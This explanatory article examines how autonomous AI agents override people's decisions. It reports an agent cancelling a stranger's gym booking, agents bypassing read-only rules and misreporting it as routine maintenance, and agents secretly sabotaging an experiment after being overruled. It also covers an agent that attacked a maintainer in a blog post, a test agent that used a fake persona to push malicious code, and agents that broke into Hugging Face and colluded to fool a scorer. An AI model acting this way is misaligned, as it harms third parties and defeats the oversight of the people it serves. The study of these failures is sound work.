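# When the decisions of autonomous software agents conflict with human decisions on the internet

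## What a collision is, shown by one gym booking

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use agents on the internet to book, buy, write, negotiate and change computer systems, often on sites that also serve other people and have rules that somebody chose. A *collision* occurs when an agent's decision defeats or overrides one that a person or institution had made or was entitled to make. That person or institution may be the agent's own user, a stranger or the organisation running the site.

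On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a small collision. A Melbourne man had asked an agent to get him into a gym class, and by the end of the exchange a stranger had lost a place on a waiting list. Perhaps because very little was at stake, the parts of the collision are easy to tell apart.

### What the user asked for and what the agent did

The man, Andrew Bird, works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. Popular classes at the gym filled fast, and Bird was tired of reloading the booking page. He recounts in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* (Mythos is another AI model, from Anthropic) that the agent had permission to book gym classes. The agent was OpenClaw, a free program. Fortune (2026) describes it as giving a chatbot the tools and autonomy to deal directly with its user's computer and with others across the internet.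 OpenClaw works with whichever language model its user connects, and Bird had connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, dates the events to April 2026. By then Bird was already using the agent for email, a calendar and restaurant bookings, and he gave it instructions over WhatsApp.

Bird began by asking for a booking. The agent reported that it had found a way to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, which Bird had not asked for. Accounts differ on how far ahead. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a version with "several weeks", while SigmaLive gives months.

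Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. He did not mention removing anybody. The agent replied that the booking software had no check on cancelling other people's reservations, and that it had tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the person at the head of the list. This moved Bird up only to third.

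The agent could not undo the cancellation when told to. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software verified a customer's identity before accepting a reservation or a request to join a waiting list, but not before accepting a cancellation. The agent could therefore take a stranger off the list but could not put them back, and that person would have to rejoin at the end. Bird then had the agent draft an email telling the software's supplier about the flaw, and approved it for sending. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place.

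Two reports disagree about when the first cancellation happened, though in neither did Bird ask for one. The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts it before Bird's question about the waiting list, which would mean the agent removed a stranger based only on a request for a class. If it came afterwards, as SigmaLive reports, Bird's question prompted it.

The story rests largely on Bird's own account and on the messages that the ABC published. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted considerable public scepticism about it, because Bird's employer has an interest in making AI look powerful. Bird later deleted the blog post without explaining why, and declined a BBC interview. The supplier of the booking software told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters.

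A test by the security firm Aikido makes the account much more plausible. Aikido built an imitation gym site with the two weaknesses the press had described and connected an April 2026 build of OpenClaw running the same Claude model. It then held ten conversations with the agent, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), the agent went past the booking limit in nine of the ten runs, and in five of those it did so after the user's first message. In two runs it cancelled another (invented) customer's reservation. The researchers never explicitly told it to exploit a flaw.

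These runs cannot confirm what happened in Melbourne, but they show that the same software and model can produce both acts without being told to. They also temper Schneier's conclusion that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability in anything, because no other customer lost a place in eight of the ten runs, and Aikido expected more refusals with the model's extended reasoning on, which it had left off. Ten runs on one imitation site are too few to give a rate for agents in general. But if the true rate were near two in ten, a gym where many customers used agents would regularly have strangers' bookings cancelled.

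### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. People make it into an agent by giving it instructions and access to tools such as web search, as PBS explained in its coverage of the case. A *tool* is an operation that ordinary software performs when the model calls for it, such as opening a page, reading a file, or sending a request to a server. The program that connects the model to its tools, often called a harness, runs a loop.

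1. The user states a goal in everyday language.
2. The harness passes the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far.
3. The model returns text naming the next action.
4. The harness performs that action and adds the result, the *observation*, to the record.
5. The model receives the longer record and picks another action. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or somebody stops it.

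At the gym, the loop would have run roughly like this. The goal is a place in a class. The agent sends requests to the booking service through its API (application programming interface), which lets programs communicate with the service directly instead of through its web pages. One request names a date beyond the permitted period, and the service accepts it. That acceptance becomes an observation that can affect every later step. When Bird asks about the waiting list, the model selects a cancellation to find out what the service permits, and the service accepts that too.

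In the last step, the agent answered Bird's question about the list by trying, whereas a person might have looked at the gym's terms or asked at the desk. On a live system, a trial has the same effect as the real thing. Nothing in an agent's loop itself separates finding out whether an action is possible from carrying it out, so only the model's judgement, or a control that people have added around it, can make that distinction.

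An ordinary *script*, by contrast, repeats steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. A booking script might send one request the minute reservations open, and stop with an error if the class is full. It would change another customer's reservation only if its programmer had written that step, and anyone could find the step by reading the script. In Melbourne, the model produced the cancellation step during the run, so Bird could not have found it in advance by inspecting OpenClaw.

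If Bird had asked a *chatbot*, it might have described the same flaw, and Bird would then have had to decide whether to use it. Early users nicknamed the program "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. An agent can act on an idea itself, so the human decision may come only at the start, when the user sets the goal and grants access. That access can include the user's computer, files and online services (Krebs on Security, 2026).

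None of this is particular to OpenClaw. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that any harness could have done the same, and that the latest models from the leading labs will usually refuse. If so, whether the stranger keeps their place depends on which model someone else has chosen to connect.

### Whose decision gave way

Bird was the *user*, the person or organisation whose instructions an agent acts on. The user sets the agent's *delegated authority*, the actions it is permitted to take on the user's behalf. Bird had permitted the agent to book classes, but not to cancel anyone else's reservation. He could not have permitted that, because he had no right to do it himself. It was up to Bird to decide whether to pursue a booking that way, but the agent decided before he could. His attempt to reverse the result is fair evidence that he would have decided against it.

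Some observers put more of this on Bird. The security researcher Florian Roth, whose argument The Next Web reports, pointed out that Bird had asked to be moved to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way of doing it. On this reading, the agent pursued what its user wanted, and there was no real conflict between them. This objection has some force if Bird asked before the cancellation. But people ask receptionists for such things without meaning that someone else should be removed from the list, and a receptionist who could not help would say no. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget replied similarly, wondering whether Bird was supposed to specify that the gym class be booked without hacking. Even if Roth is entirely right about Bird, the agent's decision still conflicted with those of the other people involved.

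The person at the head of the list was a *third party*, someone who is affected by an agent but neither runs it nor agreed to deal with it. This person had decided to join the queue, and did so before Bird. The agent undid that decision outright. The collision is clearest here because Bird could not consent on the stranger's behalf, however the request is read, and could not give the place back afterwards.

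The gym had also made decisions, setting a period for advance booking and keeping a waiting list. A waiting list is an *institution*, which here means a lasting set of rules by which people settle something together. Other examples are markets, courts and code review before software is released. A waiting list settles who gets a scarce place without anyone having to argue for it, and it works because the people on it can count on their position.

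The agent overrode the gym's decision even though the gym's own software accepted every request. No gym intends its customers to cancel one another's places, so what the software accepted is poor evidence of what the gym had decided. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had not created the vulnerability and had only found it faster than a human would. That is right about the cause, and the supplier plainly should have added the missing check, but its absence only explains how the agent was able to override the gym.

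The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, described the case as unintended behaviour, in particular specification gaming. This means meeting the literal terms of an objective in a way its author did not intend. ASD said the cancellation had achieved the requested task, which overstates a move from fourth place to third. It advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve their actions, especially where an agent deals with other services or users.

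Most people would have called a pilates booking a low-risk task, and it was for Bird, but it put someone else at risk. The recommendation about other users therefore fits the case better than the one about low-risk tasks, because it draws attention to the people an agent can affect. Australian courts have not yet settled who is legally responsible for the stranger's loss.

### Where the word comes from

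Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller gave "collision" this technical use in a 2025 concept paper, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*. People tend to assess algorithms one at a time, but the damage may come from their interaction. Two algorithms can each run as their owners intended, with neither owner aware of the other's system, while the effects build up faster than anyone can monitor or intervene. Their examples of such effects include market crashes and energy supply disruptions. Chiodo and Müller also count a person as a possible party to a collision.

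Chiodo and Müller distinguish collision from *collusion*, in which systems come to act together, as when automated sellers keep prices above the competitive level. Colluding parties gain from each other's conduct. A collision requires no cooperation, and one side may never learn that the other exists.

In the Melbourne case, "unawares" describes the people better than the software. Neither the gym nor the stranger knew that an agent was at work, and Bird learned of the cancellation only afterward. But the agent's report to Bird identified the cancelled place as another person's. The wider sense of collision, which depends on whose decision gave way, covers the case whether or not anyone expected the conflict.

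### Rules for people at a screen

Booking sites rely on their visitors being human in ways their designers seldom had reason to write down. In Aikido's imitation gym, the one-week booking limit existed only in the website's interface, so requests sent directly to the server could bypass it. Such a limit holds as long as visitors use the options on the page. Nearly everyone does, because getting around the page takes technical skill and an evening of patient work, which is a lot of effort for one exercise class.

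The gap in the cancellation check was just as common. TechRepublic notes that OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, ranked missing ownership checks as the top API risk in its 2023 list. A malicious programmer could have exploited this gap at any time. The waiting list had been safe mainly because people rarely had both the skill to exploit the gap and an interest in the list. An agent gives that skill to anyone who wants a class, and harm can result without anyone intending it. Bill Simpson-Young, who heads the Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation for AI safety research, told the ABC that the world has come to run on software with holes in it, and that this arrangement stops working once capable agents work on that software at scale and speed.

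The amount of work that people can hand over has grown quickly. According to independent researchers cited by The Next Web, in 2020 an AI system working alone could finish tasks that would take a human about four seconds, and by 2026 it could finish tasks that would take about 12 hours. These figures don't measure how widely people use agents. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) suggests that billions of agents could soon be acting for people, but according to The Next Web, WIRED pointed out in the same month that most people had never used one.

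## How an agent's reading of a task departs from what its user wants

Andrew Bird never told his agent to leave other gym members' reservations alone, because hardly anyone asking for a place in a class would think to. People leave many such limits unstated in ordinary requests and expect the listener to supply them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example of a user who says "Delete old documents to free up space". The user wants to keep active projects and anything without a backup. An agent that only maximises the space it frees may start with the largest old files and destroy irreplaceable work.

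Users cannot realistically write down every limit on what an agent may do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to that of writing commercial contracts, which are routinely incomplete because covering every circumstance would be impossible or cost too much. The parties manage because they can renegotiate when they learn more, or have a court fill the gap. An agent that buys a ticket within a minute of the request leaves little time for either.

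An agent can therefore carry out an instruction perfectly and still do damage, as the deleted documents show. This is called specification gaming, though it requires no cunning. It can happen whenever an agent pursues only the stated part of a goal and treats everything else as expendable.

### A model of the incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when pursuing part of a goal ruins the rest. They describe the world by *L* attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. The person's utility *U*, which measures how good the situation is overall, increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can increase only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

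The person can change the world only through a machine. They give it a proxy, a substitute measure of success that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow, or keeps raising the proxy forever if it has no maximum. The model assumes little else about how the machine works, and gives it no aims of its own.

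If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve one that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy further, so the process would not have settled. This outcome may be harmless if the floors are tolerable.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which leaving attributes out of the proxy is harmful. The first is that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the machine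 uses. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it a machine could maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a site that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four values cannot add up to more than 100, so their total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.07 for each and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, overall utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy ended in a loss. The early rise could mislead a designer who checked only in the first week.

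Either of two changes to the model prevents the loss. The machine can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, which works as long as the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react. Neither change is easy to make, because the first requires the machine to recognise what the proxy leaves out and the second requires it to work at a human pace. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss another approach, limiting how hard a system optimises a flawed goal.

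Unlike this machine, an agent built on a language model does not maximise one fixed number, and its training on human writing lets it fill in much of what a request omits. Real agents may be far from the limit the theorem describes, and only experiments can show how far.

### The cheapest flight

The same mechanism can operate in a single purchase. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to a city, and these are the options:

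| Flight | Price | What the user would pay to avoid the inconvenience | Overall cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | £150 | £0 | £150 |
| One layover | £120 | £80 | £200 |
| Overnight layover, distant airport | £95 | £140 | £235 |

If the agent finds only the first two flights, it buys the one at £120, which is the lowest price, so its search has succeeded. The user saves £30 compared with the £150 direct flight but gets a layover they would have paid £80 to avoid, which leaves them £50 worse off.

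If the agent checks more sites and finds the third flight, the fare falls by another £25 but the inconvenience grows by £60, so the user's loss widens from £50 to £85. More searching leaves the user worse off whenever each cheaper flight adds more inconvenience than it saves in fare.

This is likely in markets where sellers discount what buyers dislike. Airlines can fill awkward flights by charging less for them, so the lowest fares in a long list tend to include some of the worst journeys. A person comparing fares by hand would probably stop after a few sites, and would notice the overnight wait. If price were unrelated to convenience, a wider search would usually help, for instance by finding a direct flight on sale at £110. The outcome also depends on the traveller's preferences. Someone who would pay only £20 to avoid a layover gains £10 by taking the £120 flight.

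Adding "direct flights only" to the request would fix this purchase but wouldn't cover baggage fees or a 4 a.m. departure.

### The *Agents of Chaos* study

The flight agent pursues only part of its user's goal. Other departures are harder to describe as an incomplete objective, and several appeared in an experiment in February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each controlled by an owner and running on its own isolated virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, access to the chat service Discord and almost unrestricted control of their machines, and they could edit their own operating instructions. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes trying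 to make them fail.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven case studies. In one, an agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. In another, two agents exchanged messages for about an hour because a non-owner had told each to answer the other. An email server stopped working after a non-owner sent ten large attachments, and the agents that had been storing a growing record of that person's messages never warned their owner. One of the Kimi agents repeatedly stopped with an unexplained error on politically sensitive subjects, so the supplier's policy overrode a legitimate request. In a more encouraging case, one agent taught another to download research papers. Two more cases concern unsafe practices spreading from agent to agent, and agents passing on libellous claims. The remaining four, on disproportionate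 responses and obedience to the wrong person, come up below.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often they do. They also disregarded OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant to serve several people at once. The agents were less independent than the paper's title suggests. They rarely scheduled work for themselves, although they could, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously.

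### Four failures with different causes

Literal reading is the departure most like an incomplete objective. An owner in the study told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop, whereas a human assistant would have assumed that one reply was enough. The owner spent several days refining the instruction and finally restricted the agent to unread mail.

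Agents can also read too much into a request. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a second model continue 100 real coding sessions in the user's role, so the agent under test had little sign that it was being tested. In one version, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits touched only comments or notes, but the user had not asked for those either. Training agents to infer more from a request might therefore make them less likely to read too little into it, but more likely to make changes nobody asked for.

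Excessive persistence begins when an agent meets an obstacle that somebody may have put there on purpose. Lim and Neo gave the same three models a task that required changing a file marked read-only, and the models bypassed the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the restriction as deliberate, removed it, described this as routine maintenance and never raised it with the user.

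A model might reasonably assume that a file is read-only by mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against changing read-only files. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped changing them entirely. Kimi K3 changed them less often than before, but still did so in 13 of 100 sessions, once just after restating the rule.

An agent may also understand an instruction but take it from the wrong person. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested did most of what non-owners asked, unless the request looked plainly suspicious. One researcher invented an urgent deadline, and an agent called Ash gave him a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another researcher posed as Ash's owner. Ash detected the deception in their existing channel, but accepted the same impostor in a new private channel and deleted its own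 memory and instructions on request. A better description of Ash's tasks would not have told it who its owner was.

An agent's response is disproportionate when it sacrifices far more than the problem justifies. Someone other than its owner had given the agent Ash a secret, a fictional password, and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After considering alternatives, it offered to wipe its entire email setup, and did so once the non-owner had approved twice. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software. Asking the non-owner to change the password would have been enough. In another case, a researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post, and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash first offered to remove the name, then deleted its records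 of several people and agreed to leave the server. The escalation ended when its owner intervened with a single message.

An agent may also act disproportionately because it objects to the task itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) simulated an AI company whose staff had overruled an agent's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. The other eleven models each interfered in at most 13 of 20 runs, and almost always told the staff. An open refusal would have left the decision with the people entitled to make it. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 runs that it might be in a test, so these counts are weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday use.

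### Failures in the public record

Laboratory cases don't show whether such things happen to ordinary users. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents from two databases of AI failures into twelve failure modes, and an incident could belong to more than one. They also recorded whether the agent had low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each contribution it made, or high autonomy, meaning it led the work while people delegated, approved or watched.

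| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
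| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |

In the largest group of cases, boundary violations, an agent did more than its user understood they had delegated. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Explicit limits do not always prevent this. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database even though he had imposed a freeze on changes. Commands to stop can also fail. A director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email and sent it repeated stop commands from her phone, but it had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

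Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how much an agent does between points of human involvement. Operator could not have bought the eggs if it had only been allowed to report prices. When an objective is incomplete, the same misreading may therefore produce an unhelpful list or a charge on a card, depending on what the agent has permission to do.

The counts reflect what journalists chose to report, and Wang and colleagues do not treat them as rates. Their definition of an agent also includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot, so many of the 453 low-autonomy incidents involve systems that only produced text. All twelve modes occur at both levels of autonomy, partly because the researchers derived them from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. Most of the high-autonomy cases are recent, so it is difficult to separate the effect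 of autonomy from that of newer products.

### Whether more capable models infer unstated limits better

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks, each with requirements the user had not stated but the agent could discover by looking around. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks, and the weakest, a small open model from Google, did so in 4.9%. Capability evidently helps, but newer versions did not always score higher. GPT-4.1 passed 18.5% of tasks, GPT-5 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Agents often failed because they acted at once without checking, say, a calendar.

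These figures understate how well agents would do in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and the agents could not ask the user questions. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Lim and Neo's results from November 2026 are more reassuring about the typical session. Sessions were scored from 1 (lowest) to 10 for how far the agent had overstepped. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven sessions in ten scored 1. The models responded very differently to a written rule, which suggests that training matters as well as general ability.

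The program that runs the model can matter even more. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks with opportunities to overstep. In one, the user asked for a folder to be tidied, and the only copy of a company's database credentials was among the rubbish. Three of the four agent products tested deleted that copy. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs inside the program Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks on average, though this excludes runs that timed out. *SNARE* (2026) generated harmless tasks specifically to draw out overstepping, and reports it in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across 20 pairings of program and model.

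Better inference of what a user wants would not be enough if an agent recognised a limit and crossed it anyway. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity represents these actions as transgressive as it takes them. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found such actions, aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single response, and a long task can contain hundreds, so the share of tasks affected may be considerably higher. Such behaviour still appears to have become rare in normal use of at least one leading model.

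### Careless and contradictory instructions

Users are partly responsible. They leave out things they could easily have said, approve actions without thinking them through, and ask for results that their own rules forbid. For example, the non-owner who twice approved wiping Ash's email had a clear chance to stop it.

Qu and colleagues ran 76 tasks in Claude Code with three models, once with a passage stating what the user permitted and once without it. Depending on the model, 0% to 3.9% of runs included an unauthorised action with the passage, compared with 15.8% to 21.1% without it. The researchers had picked these tasks by hand, and the effect was much weaker in a broader set where they also varied other features. For one model, the gap shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the scope of a task takes little effort and is worth doing, but these results do not support treating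 careless wording as the main cause of overreach.

Contradictory instructions test the agent more fairly, because it cannot follow them all. Once Lim and Neo added the rule about the read-only file, the user was asking for a change that the project prohibited. Two models obeyed the rule every time, so the contradiction did not force Kimi K3 to break it. The founder who lost his database had stated the relevant limit more than once.

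In practice, users also cannot be expected to write down every limit on what an agent may do. They can list the files and expenses they want to protect, because they know about them and would suffer the loss. They have much less reason to think of strangers the agent might affect, and may not know those people exist.

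## Harm to people who never hired the agent

A traveller whose agent books the wrong flight finds out at the airport at the latest, and can then complain, reword the next request or stop using the agent. When an agent causes a stranger a loss while completing a task, the user sees only the finished task. Unless the stranger complains, neither the user nor the agent's supplier has any reason to think that something went wrong.

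### How faithful service can harm a stranger

Suppose a user asks an agent to keep their options open for dinner on Saturday. The agent reserves tables at four restaurants that allow free cancellation, then cancels three of them an hour before the meal. The user gets what they wanted at no charge. If two of the three restaurants cannot fill the table in time and each loses £60, they have lost £120 between them to give the user a choice that the user might have paid £5 for.

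If an action is worth *u* to the user and costs everybody else *c*, an agent that considers only its user acts whenever *u* is greater than zero, but people taken together gain only when *u* is greater than *c*. When *u* is between zero and *c*, as when the user gains £5 and others lose £120, an agent that serves its user correctly leaves people worse off overall. Economists call this kind of cost to others an externality. Even a net gain would not show that the action was justified, since the stranger may have had every right to refuse. The gym member in Melbourne would have had a fair complaint however badly Bird wanted the class.

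When an agent fails its own user, as with the deleted documents, understanding the user's wishes better would prevent the damage. That understanding protects strangers only as far as the user cares about them. If the user is indifferent, a more capable agent may find more actions that harm other people.

An agent can also fail its user and harm strangers in the same run, as happened in three incidents in 2026. These examples are less clear-cut than the restaurant tables because the people running the agents gained little or nothing. Still, the strangers' losses did not count against the agents' tasks.

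### An attack on a volunteer who refused some code

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone may propose a change to its code by opening a *pull request*, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. Poor AI-written submissions had become so common that the maintainers began to require a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change. Shambaugh describes this policy in his first post about the affair, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026, copy in the AI Incident Database).

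In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent operating under the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request for a minor speed improvement. The maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request.

The agent then researched him, published a blog post of about 1,100 words, and linked to it from the closed request. The post accused him by name of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh thinks the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. He did not accept it, but he spent hours that day writing a public reply. He also worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and treat it as true.

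The person running the agent came forward anonymously six days later. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, published on Shambaugh's own site, The Shamblog, the operator says the goal was to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The agent was to manage its own schedule and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator replied "you should act more professional" and left it running.

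The Shamblog reports no sign of a jailbreak, a prompt built to get a model past its safety training. A file describing the agent's personality called it a programming god and included instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down, but also not to be an "asshole". No one took the ordinary precaution of reading the agent's posts before they went out. The operator also switched among models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent did.

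Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the timing. According to The Shamblog, the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This strongly suggests that software was running the account, but it shows much less about who chose the target, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any point in those 59 hours. Nobody outside has seen the agent's full records. The agent later apologised, which fits poorly with a person using it to make trouble.

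### A government test that reached real developers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the most advanced AI models could do, including if criminals used them. In July 2026 it was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

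A single Mythos 5 agent caused most of the trouble. It found myNetwork, a real open-source network scanner, and wrongly linked its developer to the challenge. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent expected harmful code in myNetwork to give it control of a system inside the cyber range. The developers had no connection to the challenge, so they could not have helped the agent even if they had given in.

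The agent submitted its code as a pull request. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, noticed it while looking for projects to improve his CV. More than 20 of his internship applications had failed that summer. Demir posted a warning, and the agent replied that the code was harmless. The agent then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree with its own reply and press the maintainer to accept the code.

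Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions and stood by them, and the maintainer rejected the code. Demir learned only later, from AISI, that he had been arguing with software.

The agent invented the engineer as part of a plan. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it timed the second account's comment to look like independent feedback. The agent also altered its earlier submission to look innocent and wrote directly to the maintainers under false names. A diagram Willison reproduces shows that the whole sequence took 34.5 hours, and that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where Demir, an outsider who was suspicious of the code, tested it. If he had opened the code on his everyday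 computer, he might have become the main victim.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI staff noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though the developers and Demir lost time to a dispute that nobody had asked them to join.

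AISI had switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. It had also given the agents open access to the internet, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs live. AISI had not instructed the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

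In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. This can explain only part of the behaviour, because agents overstepped in other runs with correct instructions.

AISI does not know whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. The agent's reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes treated everything as part of the test. The result for Demir was the same either way. A clearer boundary around the test would help with an agent that mistakes a maintainer for a character in an exercise, but it might do little about one that knows the maintainer is real and lies anyway.

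### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The maintainers of matplotlib and myNetwork each had a chance to say no, but Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets, did not. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, announced that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems, though the company did not yet know whose they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

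OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a *flag*, a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these unsolved tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

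OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. These figures come from METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR and Redwood are independent research organisations that OpenAI invited in.)

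OpenAI first reported that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed and the attack could not have improved their scores.

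| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI sees activity of this kind in late May |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks out an internal OpenAI service, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which erases the messages; agents regain internet access and start a new board |
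| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
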